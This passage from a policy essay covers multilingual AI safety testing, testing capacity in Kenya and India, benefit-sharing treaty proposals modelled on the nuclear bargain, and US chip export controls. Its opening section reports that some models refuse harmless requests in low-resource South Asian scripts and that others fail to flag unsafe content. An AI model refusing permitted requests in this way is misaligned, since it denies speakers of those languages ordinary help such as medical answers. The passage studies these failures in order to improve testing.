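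*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) measured the consistency of safety verdicts across 12 South Asian languages with more than 1.2 billion speakers. Verdicts on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. If agreement means an identical verdict in all twelve, this figure is less alarming than it sounds, because languages that each independently matched the usual verdict 84% of the time would all match only about 12% of the time. Some models failed to flag unsafe content, while others refused harmless requests written in low-resource scripts. A Telugu speaker who cannot get an answer to an ordinary medical question loses a beneficial use of AI, which is the harm that critics of safety rules complain about. Better testing in Telugu would reduce both kinds of error, which makes this the best example of safety and inclusion supporting each other.

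*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured how strongly the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal in English appears when models receive harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most combinations of language and model, the signal was less than 10% as strong as in English. This may help explain why safeguards fail, but a weak signal may still be enough to produce a refusal, so the measurement is not a failure rate.

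These studies support the claim that safe results in English do not guarantee safety in other languages. The size of the gap varies with the model, the harm and the year, so no single figure describes it. Several of the models were small or old when tested, so the results may overstate the gap in the best closed models of late 2026. The results are more relevant to users who can afford to host only a small open model.

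Developers have begun to respond with multilingual safety filters. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that two filters released in 2025, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, cover 17 and 119 languages respectively. Both rely substantially on machine-translated English safety data, and translation cannot add risks that the English data omitted.

The case for Kenya having its own testers rests on what local people notice, not on language alone, since a company in California could hire Kiswahili speakers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites Kenyan criticism that HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, neglects tropical diseases and assumes Western clinical conditions. Canadian annotators in the ten-language test found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not describe an offence in Canada, where the copyright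 had expired.

Automated grading is also least reliable in the languages where outside testers would need it most. In the test of agents, automated grades differed from human grades in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the grading model. Adan and colleagues report that the disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most risk categories.

### Rules that countries helped to write

Advocates of inclusion also argue that countries will not trust or follow rules they had no part in making. Okolo and Raji describe how imported rules can miss local problems. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy, for example, treats environmental damage and threats to African values as major categories of risk. It reflects the pollution of the continent's land and water by foreign companies' mines and oil wells. The EU's AI Act instead sorts systems by level of risk, from minimal to unacceptable.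 A country that copied the Act might regulate chatbots closely and overlook a data centre's use of scarce water.

Podar and colleagues use historical parallels to show what happens when countries are left out. In the 1980s and 1990s, companies in rich countries shipped toxic waste to places with weaker laws, until governments negotiated the Basel Convention. AI companies might similarly move risky products to countries with weak rules. The parallel is closer for selling finished products than for frontier training, which needs data centres that few countries have.

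Their other examples are less helpful. They cite the UN's Global Compact for Migration as an agreement weakened by lack of support, but every UN member could join the negotiations, and some, including the United States and Hungary, withdrew anyway. They also cite the 2008 Chinese milk scandal, in which contaminated formula harmed more than 300,000 children and 24 countries imposed bans. Those countries protected themselves because they could inspect or block imports, which had little to do with whether they had helped write China's food rules.

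Participation may make a rule fit better and seem fairer, but a government also needs the means to enforce it. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said that without dedicated agencies regulations exist only on paper, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. For this reason, most people who argue that safety and inclusion support each other propose building developing countries' ability to test and govern AI.

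### Testing capacity in Kenya and India

Few developing countries have an AI safety institute. Kenya is the only African member of the international network of these institutes, alongside Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. India has set up an institute but does not belong to the network. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* also lists Brazil in a second wave of countries creating institutes.

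Kenya's experience shows how a country can take part in testing without controlling it. Adan and colleagues distinguished design authority, the power to decide what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, control of the compute, data, funding and model access a test requires. They traced each institute's role in the network's three published joint tests, held between November 2024 and July 2025. The table covers five of the ten members and gives the number of tests in which each member had each role.

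| Institute | Took part in a documented role | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the ten-language test, Kenyan staff judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. They contributed more to the test of agents, building ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Apart from Kenya and the leaders, only one institute contributed new tasks. Singapore then ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Each report lists four Kenyan authors. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no dedicated compute on the public record. They give no budget for the institute.

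Suppose a Kenyan bank wanted to know next year whether a new model would help a customer impersonate someone else. The institute has suitable tasks but no documented arrangement for running them again, and more money on the same terms would not necessarily create one. Adan and colleagues want each participant to have direct access to models and to lead at least one part of a joint test.

The obstacle may be smaller than Adan and colleagues suggest. Canada, a rich country, did not run models either, so Kenya's role could reflect an agreed division of labour. They acknowledge this, and also that a country may have had a role that the reports don't mention. Singapore also put the data and metrics from the ten-language test in an open-source toolkit, which Kenyan staff could use on rented hardware.

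India has more money but a looser organisation. Its institute is a hub through which universities and companies take on projects, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser. The government chose eight projects in a first round and five more from over 400 proposals in a second (Press Information Bureau, 2025). The institute is part of the wider IndiaAI Mission. The government cut the mission's 2025–26 budget from 2,000 crore rupees to 800 crore, then allotted 1,000 crore (roughly $110 million) for 2026–27. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) finds that much of the spending so far has gone on compute subsidies and that the mission's other parts have received little funding.

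Lack of money is only part of the problem, because the mission has not spent all the money it has. ThePrint's *India's AI Mission is flying blind without technocrats* cites a parliamentary committee's finding that the mission used only 32% of its 2025–26 allocation, and blames a lack of permanent technical staff. India's access to Mythos also went to CERT-In rather than to the safety institute. In October 2026, more than a year after the government had announced a safety institute, the Hindustan Times still published an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*.

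Researchers can sometimes do useful testing without an institute. Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects and rated only two as highly independent. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used about 20 hours of GPU time, paid for by an American foundation, to study speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. South African universities built a test of sentiment analysis in five languages using their own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers who labelled the data. Other teams depended on free credits from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which often also made the models being tested. All 12 projects relied on temporary resources, so none could guarantee that it would test future models.

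### The case for electricity first

A finance minister might reasonably object that a poor country has more urgent needs than AI safety. Okolo and Raji report that only 27% of people in low-income countries and 37% in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. Someone without electricity or a connection gains nothing from a safer chatbot. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* titles its discussion of developing countries "Adopt and adapt, then advance". The Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* likewise describes governments' main question as how to turn AI into public value with limited money.

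The objection is strongest against spending on frontier risk. Kenya has no company training frontier models, and a Kenyan laboratory that repeated British tests for bioweapons risk would add little to the British findings. Kenya would do better to obtain the British results, and Kenya and its neighbours could share the few specialists needed to interpret them.

It is much weaker against local testing, which costs little. At $3 an hour, Sunbird's GPU time would cost about $60. Salaries cost far more, but a team of ten with $1 million a year would spend only $5 million over five years. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* gives a figure of Sh152 billion (about $1.2 billion) for the country's AI strategy, so the team would use about 0.4% of that. The strategy aims at wide adoption in healthcare, farming, education and public services, where an undetected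 fault could affect many people at once. Staffing is a harder constraint than money, because the engineers who could test a hospital's AI system could also be building one.

Advocates also argue that timing matters. Digital Watch reports that Sangbu Kim of the World Bank wants developing countries to build safety into AI systems before deploying them widely. Wiaterek and colleagues cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated. A government can switch off a chatbot far more easily than it can recover the cost of a reactor, so not every AI project needs a long review first. Harm from systems that decide who receives credit or welfare payments is harder to undo, because people may lose income before anyone finds the fault.

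In India, Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, makes a similar distinction. He told Business Standard (*AI agents raise safety concerns*, 2026) that India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models", and that a blanket AI law could burden start-ups. He would keep rules for models voluntary until an Indian laboratory trains one at frontier scale, but make rules binding now for uses such as hiring, credit, insurance and public services. A poorer country could also regulate uses first, starting with the few systems its ministries are about to buy.

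## The view that restrictions should be paid for with shared benefits

A country that trains local testers still lacks the chips or models that a safety rule keeps from it. Advocates of benefit sharing want a bargain in which countries without frontier AI agree to restrict what they build or import, and the leading countries share AI's benefits with them in return.

Similar bargains exist in other fields. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites the Nagoya Protocol, under which those who use a country's genetic resources share the gains with it. The paper also mentions the argument that people everywhere should receive some of AI's benefits because they bear some of its risk. That argument would entitle even a country that had conceded nothing to a share.

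Proposals to apply the idea to advanced AI go back to at least 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlined a body that would pool members' resources, acquire or develop AI systems, and distribute them to people the market underserves. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed a treaty organisation that would share the benefits of its research among member states, although security checks might limit who could work there.

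### Forms of payment

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, divide the benefits that could be shared into development resources, access to finished systems, and money. Development resources include compute, data and skilled staff, which help a country build its own systems. They are useful mainly in combination, since a laboratory can do little with data if it lacks the compute to train on it.

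Access is quicker to provide. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $18 for a million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and a million of output. That was roughly 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, so a subsidy could have meaningfully helped users there. But prices were falling quickly, and a subsidy would not have reached people without an internet connection.

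Money is the most flexible payment, because the recipient can spend it on power lines or schools if those matter more. It could come from taxes on AI companies or from a "windfall clause", a company's promise to donate part of any profits above a very high level. Such a promise is hard to obtain because company directors may have a legal duty to put shareholders first.

Givers and recipients may prefer different kinds of benefits. A government that wants technological independence will ask for chips and engineers, while a leading state that wants allies will prefer to offer access it can withdraw.

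### Three proposed agreements

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies lead an agreement with three linked commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes. Those that gained most from AI would fund benefits for other members, especially in the Global South. All members would help keep high-risk models, and the chips needed to build them, from non-members.

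The benefits would partly compensate members for the burden of the rules. Recipients could choose among cash, training, subsidised models, help adapting those models to local needs, and computing capacity to run them. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes building on existing American chip export controls. An international agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, participating countries would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that met those standards.

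The agreement would begin with a registry of chips and their owners, then add random audits and security features on the chips. Belfield estimates that about one in 400,000 chips produced would be covered, so phones and laptops would be unaffected. In return for accepting the restrictions, countries would get permission to buy the chips, which is worth little to a ministry that cannot afford a $400,000 server. Such a ministry would depend on the agency's help with skills and infrastructure.

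Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose much stricter limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, and believe that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

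Member states could keep using existing models and would normally receive approval to buy chips, while non-members would normally be refused. An executive council would govern the agreement. Its only initial members would be the United States and China, and each could veto the technical staff's decisions. If access and promises of security did not persuade other countries to join, council members could use sanctions.

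| Agreement | What a country without frontier AI gives | What it gets | What the leaders give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Safety rules at home and help in denying technology to non-members | A choice of models, computing capacity, training or cash | Rules for their own companies, and funding |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Safety rules, chip tracking and monitoring | Permission to import the most advanced chips | Rules for their own companies, and chip exports to compliant states |
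| Superintelligence agreement | Large training runs and some AI research | Chips and existing models for permitted uses | Further frontier training and, for the United States, its lead |

How much a poorer country gives up depends on where the limits begin. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that proposed treaties would start regulating training at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s would reach the lower threshold in about 18 hours and the higher one in about 20 years. A high threshold therefore takes away an option few countries have, while a low one affects universities that already train small models. Under the superintelligence agreement, a university would need permission from two foreign powers to train a model of its national language on 16 H100s for a month.

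### The condition for joining

A government has reason to join such an agreement if

**promised benefit × chance of delivery + value of reduced risk > what it gives up.**

Suppose that by joining an agreement, a country would give up 10 units of value, receive a promised benefit of 15 and gain 2 from greater safety. If it thinks the chance of delivery is 50%, joining is worth 15 × 0.5 + 2 = 9.5, which is less than it gives up, so it refuses. At 60%, joining is worth 11, so it signs. Whether the country accepts the same offer therefore depends on how credible it finds the promise, and the break-even point is (10 − 2) ÷ 15, or about 53%.

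A larger promised benefit can offset some doubt about whether it will be delivered. At a 50% chance of delivery, raising the promised benefit from 15 to 20 would raise the value of joining to 12. But a larger promise is harder to keep, so the country may believe it less.

The condition leaves out several features of real bargains, and the table adds them to the example one at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance of delivery | Value of joining | Value it must exceed | Decision |
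|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country gains the 2 in safety even if it stays out | 60% | 9 | 10 | Refuses |
| A broken promise does 4 units of extra damage | 60% | 9.4 | 10 | Refuses |
| A free alternative already supplies 9 of the 15 | 100% | 8 | 10 | Refuses |
| Staying out costs the country 3 | 50% | 9.5 | 7 | Signs |

A small country may expect others to make AI safer whether or not it joins, which gives it a reason to stay out and avoid the limits. If it joins and the promised help is later withdrawn, it may be more vulnerable than if it had never received any, because, as Dennis and colleagues point out, it has planned around that help. For example, a hospital that closed its records department to rely on a donated AI system might struggle to keep records after losing the system.

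Free alternatives can make even a fully credible offer of benefits too small to persuade a country to accept restrictions. A ministry that can download a Chinese model three months behind the frontier will value subsidised American access only for what it adds to that model. O'Keefe expects such offers to compete with Chinese technological aid that has fewer conditions, and Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread.

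A country may sign an agreement that leaves it worse off than before if staying out would be even worse. In the last row of the table, the country gives up 10 for something worth 9.5 because it would lose 3 by refusing. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could create this situation deliberately by restricting technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offering to ease the restriction. The Secure Chips Agreement would be open to that criticism if it cut off countries that can now buy chips freely.

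### Making the promise credible

Rich countries' record on aid gives recipients reason to doubt promises of shared benefits. The United Nations has long asked developed countries to spend 0.7% of national income on aid, but only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million to help developing countries build skills in AI and gain access to it, which was less than two cents per person in low- and middle-income countries. Recipients can also weigh American promises against the June 2026 order that limited access to Anthropic's models.

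*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests several ways to make promises more believable. Governments could build a track record by keeping small commitments before they make large ones. They could also divide an agreement into reversible steps, so that neither side risks much at once. If the country in the example made its concessions in five equal stages and stopped at the first missed payment, it would lose 2 units instead of 10.

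A leading state could also place something valuable in escrow with a third party, which would hand it over if the state broke its promise. Suppose the escrow guaranteed the country 6 of the promised 15. Even with a 50% chance of receiving the other 9, joining would be worth 6 + 4.5 + 2 = 12.5, and the country would sign.

These methods work less well as the stakes rise. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that a state with extremely advanced AI might be able to break nearly any commitment with few consequences, because sanctions and even military threats would no longer deter it. If other states expected this, they might refuse a deal they would otherwise want. China, for instance, would be unlikely to stop developing its best models in return for access that Washington could later cut off. It might insist on a say in decisions about the American models, which the essay calls power-sharing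 because it changes the balance between the two states.

### The nuclear precedent

These proposals are modeled on the bargain over nuclear technology. In 1953, President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech proposed spreading the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting the danger. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 to promote the technology and to check that nobody diverted the agency's help to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1970 and now has 191 parties.

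Countries without nuclear weapons promised in the treaty never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article VI committed all parties, including those with nuclear weapons, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

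Delivery has been uneven. The IAEA, which by Belfield's count includes 178 of the 193 UN members, helps its members use nuclear techniques in medicine, farming and power generation. But the treaty set no amounts or deadlines for assistance, and the agency's cooperation programme relies on voluntary contributions. Only about 30 countries generate nuclear power, but reactors are expensive and many governments never wanted one, so the low number is weak evidence of a broken promise. O'Keefe acknowledges that some in the Global South feel the agency's benefit-sharing programmes have fallen short.

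India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested nuclear weapons, yet in 2008 the main supplier countries agreed to allow civilian nuclear trade with it. India thus received much of what the treaty offered to countries that complied with it. If countries can get the benefits without joining, promising those benefits gives them little reason to join.

Critics say the treaty fixed a hierarchy because it recognises only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. All five still have nuclear weapons, which every other party must forgo. Dennis and colleagues note that this inequality has become more contentious over time, and Belfield expects similar complaints about the Secure Chips Agreement. However, that agreement would let a country regain access by meeting the standards, while the treaty's 1967 cutoff permanently excludes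 other countries from nuclear-weapon status. The superintelligence agreement is closer to the nuclear hierarchy because it names two powers as the initial rulers, although they could admit others.

Even so, Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states. The exceptions are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed, and North Korea, which signed and later left. For many countries the main gain was probably security, since a state without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours have none. In the joining condition, a high value for reduced risk could make up for unreliable help with reactors.

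An AI agreement would offer most countries less security of this kind. Kenya gains almost nothing if Tanzania promises not to train a frontier model, because Tanzania would not have trained one anyway. Kenya would become safer mainly if the United States and China limited their own development. The added safety, like the money, therefore depends on a promise by the leading AI countries, and a sceptical government would discount both.

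### Differences between AI and uranium

A nuclear supplier that gives away a reactor has to build another for itself, but an AI developer can copy a finished model at almost no cost. The main expense of sharing the model is the computing power needed to run it. Access worth 15 to a recipient might therefore cost the giver only 3 or 4, which makes generous bargains easier to offer. Easy copying also makes mistakes permanent, because a recipient that holds the model's parameters can copy them too.

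Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to separate for AI chips than for uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%, so inspectors can measure the difference. But the same AI chips that run a hospital's diagnostic system can also train a model to find software flaws. O'Keefe calls this the most glaring weakness of the comparison, since AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. A country that gives up chips therefore gives up much more ordinary economic value, so it has to receive more in return.

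Scher and colleagues suggest that slow cables could keep a data centre from large-scale training while still letting it run finished models, because training currently requires much faster connections between chips. But inspectors would find it harder to tell what a finished model was doing than to check for training. A country could honour a ban on training and still use a capable model for cyberattacks.

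The two bargains also differ in how long the shared goods stay useful. Enriched uranium remains usable for a very long time, but Belfield points out that AI chips quickly fall behind newer generations. A country that left the agreement with a stockpile of chips would soon lose its place at the frontier. For the same reason, members that stay need new chips every few years and remain dependent on their suppliers.

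Better methods keep lowering the compute that a dangerous model requires. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would take 1/81 as much after four years. The agreement would have to keep lowering its thresholds or restrict research, as their draft does. Members could then give up more each year in return for the benefits they negotiated at the start.

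### The objection that sharing spreads danger

Sharing can spread dangerous technology. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. O'Keefe worries that a country could similarly accept AI chips or model parameters, then leave the agreement and keep them.

Dennis and colleagues add that helping more developers reach the frontier could increase the pressure to skip safety tests. They also cite models of competition in which sharing technology makes a race more likely, because a country that was too far behind to compete gains a chance of winning. They accept that some forms of sharing could do more harm than good.

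Advocates reply that the danger depends on what leading states share. Funding for power lines or clinics does not help anyone build a bioweapon. A leading state could also offer a model built only for a task such as diagnosing crop disease, or an older general model that it hosts itself and monitors for misuse. Cloud companies could provide compute and check that customers were not using it to train high-risk models. These options address much of the objection, at least where the aim is better public services rather than a national AI industry.

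A benefit that the giver can monitor and withdraw is safer to share, but the recipient has less reason to count on it. Holding money in escrow or signing long contracts for hosted models could reduce this problem. It is hardest to solve for countries that want to build their own frontier systems, because nobody could take back the chips and model parameters that would make them independent.

### The objection that leaders have no reason to pay

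A leading state could keep its best technology, sell what it considers safe and ignore countries that cannot compete. Its voters may also resent paying for computing power in other countries. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most to national strength, which is also when other countries would most want a share.

Countries that lead in AI have selfish reasons to share its benefits. The United States needed cooperation from Japan and the Netherlands to enforce its chip controls, and a wider agreement would need still more partners. Subsidised access can win future customers for American companies before Chinese companies reach them. Some sharing also protects the giver directly. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions, and tools that help a poor country detect a new disease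 would protect rich countries too.

These motives are real, but they mainly justify sharing benefits with countries that make chip equipment, host large data centres or might otherwise join a rival bloc. They give little reason to share benefits with a poor country that has no chip industry and a small market. If benefits go to the countries whose cooperation is valuable, the bargain could reduce the danger from AI and still widen the gap between middle-income countries and the poorest.

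Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, offer a different basis for sharing. They argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to it and have nothing to trade. One argument is that nobody chooses where to be born, and another is that inventions draw on knowledge that people around the world have built up together. They also appeal to human rights, but concede that this argument weakens once people's basic needs are met.

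A moral claim to a share of AI's gains changes what a fair agreement could demand, but it does not make governments pay, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave open how to deliver the benefits. A leading state could still refuse to share a model that might help someone build a weapon, since a claim to benefit from AI does not cover every technology. But if people are entitled to a share of the gains, the state would find it much harder to justify withholding a crop-disease model from farmers on the grounds that their government had rejected a treaty.

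## The view that a concentrated lead is safer

Defenders of a concentrated lead think the gap at the frontier protects everyone, including countries far behind, as long as careful developers hold the lead. They do not treat the gap as a harm that leading countries must compensate others for. The rival they have in mind is nearly always China. The gap between the United States and Kenya matters to them mainly because chips sold to one country can end up in another.

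### How a lead could reduce the danger

Fewer developers mean fewer chances of a serious mistake. Suppose each frontier developer independently had a 2% chance every year of releasing something disastrous. The chance of at least one disaster in a year would be about 6% with three developers and 33% with twenty. A government could also keep inspectors at three companies more easily than at twenty.

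A lead also gives the leader time for precautions. Suppose a company trains a model that can break into banking software, and the company needs four months to test it and help banks repair the flaws. If its nearest rival is six months behind, the company can finish this work and still release first, but if the rival is two months behind, the company has to cut the work short or give up its lead. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) applies this reasoning to countries and argues that a tighter race puts more pressure on democracies to neglect safety. It favors democracies pulling ahead of their rivals, not speeding up AI everywhere.

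They also think it matters who leads. They compare AI development under authoritarian governments to Chernobyl, where secrecy and reluctance to report bad news contributed to the disaster. But China does regulate AI. It has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Those rules also restrict content, so the delay does not show that Chinese regulators would catch a model that could help someone design a pathogen.

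Another argument is that a lead keeps dangerous capabilities from hostile states and groups. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) warns that mass chip exports would let many more people train hazardous models, which leading companies usually keep private until they have safeguards. This concern applies mainly to states, because a terrorist group is unlikely to build a data centre and would more likely download a published model or steal one. For such groups, limits on access to models matter more than limits on chip exports.

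These arguments work better for a single leading company than for a leading country. An American lead over China does not stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from racing one another or reduce the number of American developers. To get the full benefit, the US government would also have to regulate the race among American companies.

### How much to supply to partner countries

Supporters of an American lead disagree about how much computing power other countries should have. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) recommends keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, while supplying partners elsewhere with computing power below that level. It names six priority partners, none of them African. It proposes individual agreements with Brazil and India, and supports large data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as long as neither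 country overtakes the United States.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues are warier of the Gulf states, because those states have ties to China and are interested in using AI for surveillance. War is also a risk there. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues prefer a loose coalition of democracies whose members would get chips on preferential terms.

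The AI Frontiers essay recommends renting out chips rather than selling them, because a seller has no control over how the buyer uses them. For countries that want their own data centre, it suggests partnerships in which an American developer continues to oversee the models.

CNAS's approach could allow a data centre in Nairobi with chips somewhat behind the best, while the rental approach would give a Kenyan start-up an account with an American cloud company. In the coalition, Kenya's influence would depend on what it could contribute, such as land, clean power or capital.

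### Chip controls and the diffusion rule

The United States has relied mainly on chip export controls to keep its lead. The US Commerce Department imposed them on China in October 2022. In 2023 it extended them to countries in the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) reports that smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia.

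In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department published the diffusion rule, which divided the world's countries into three tiers. America's 18 closest allies could buy chips with almost no restrictions, while countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained cut off. Everyone else, including India and Kenya, fell into a middle tier with limits on how many they could buy.

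The limits used Nvidia's H100 accelerator as a rough unit. The table shows what they would have meant, assuming each H100 costs about $31,000 and runs nonstop at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Real training runs are less efficient, so they take longer.

| H100 equivalents | Limit in the middle tier | Approximate cost | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | Imports per company per year without a licence | $53 million | 1.9 years |
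| 50,000 | Total per country for 2025–27 | $1.6 billion | 23 days |
| 100,000 | Total per country with an agreement with Washington | $3.1 billion | 12 days |

Kenya would probably have run out of money before it reached the cap. Spending its AI strategy's entire $1.2 billion on H100s would buy only about 38,000, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. The cap was more likely to constrain India, which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected to reach 50,000 chips quickly. Trusted American cloud companies could exceed a country's cap if they met strict security standards, but could place no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million chips could have installed 70,000 in India.

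The quantity limits restricted ambitious middle powers more than poor countries, but the ranking offended both. The rule included no way for a country to move up a tier, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought this gave the impression that Washington meant to exclude the Global South permanently.

In early May 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it would repeal the rule. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy advised it to keep the tiers but admit more allies and give India a higher cap. They also advised cutting the licence-free amount to about 300 H100s, because a buyer could set up several shell companies and collect an allowance for each. Instead, on 13 May, two days before companies would have had to comply, the department told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*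 (2025). The department objected that the rule would harm relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", as Kharon, a risk-analysis company, reported.

Individual deals replaced common limits. That month the UAE reached an agreement that, according to CNAS, enables imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Over three years, that would be 30 times the diffusion rule's basic cap for a middle-tier country. Such deals favour countries with money or strategic importance. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also doubted that Washington had enough officials to negotiate dozens of them.

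### The rules at the end of 2026

In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its policy on chip exports to China. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), officials review applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. A company's shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what it ships to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

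Chinese companies had been able to get around the controls by renting computing power. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that in 2009 the department decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported into China. Chinese companies may also have been able to avoid the controls by buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. In May 2026 the department confirmed that buyers with a Chinese parent company need a licence wherever they are, although officials disputed whether a loophole had ever existed, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

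A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts renting too. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use its chips to provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold in technical units, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The rule also formally removes most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights.

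The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The commerce secretary thought these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had warned 18 months earlier that controls on one region would push smuggling into others, perhaps including Latin America.

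Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement for the five countries, although the seller must report the transaction. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply for one. Whether or not the rule reduces smuggling, it clearly entrenches American companies' advantage.

In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and colleagues use a financial model to estimate that a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $178 million, or just under 2% of its lifetime value. A Malaysian company that waited three months for a licence might lose a similar share, while its American competitor would not. Malaysian operators could also lose Chinese customers. ByteDance and Alibaba were renting large volumes of American chips in Southeast Asia in 2025, according to AI Frontiers.

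India and Kenya are not among the five countries and no longer face possible caps. But the arms-embargo list includes Sudan and Libya as well as China, so some countries far behind in AI face strict controls for reasons that have little to do with AI.

### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

The controls appear to have kept China short of chips. An estimate in AI Frontiers put the 2025 output of Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, at 805,000 chips, well below Chinese demand. Analysts expected its output to fall in 2026 unless it could import more high-bandwidth memory, whose export Washington also restricts. Huawei did not plan to have a chip that matched the H200 before late 2027.

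Their effect on Chinese models is much less clear. Abiri cites Stanford AI Index figures in which the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. Part of the fall may be because the best models on both sides were already scoring close to the maximum on some tests.

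Measuring the gap in time avoids that problem and still shows a short lag. By Raschka's measure, the lag was about four months for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and three for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026. CNAS had expected the gap to widen as the controls took hold. It has not widened by this measure, although three months of progress may represent a larger difference in ability than it once did.

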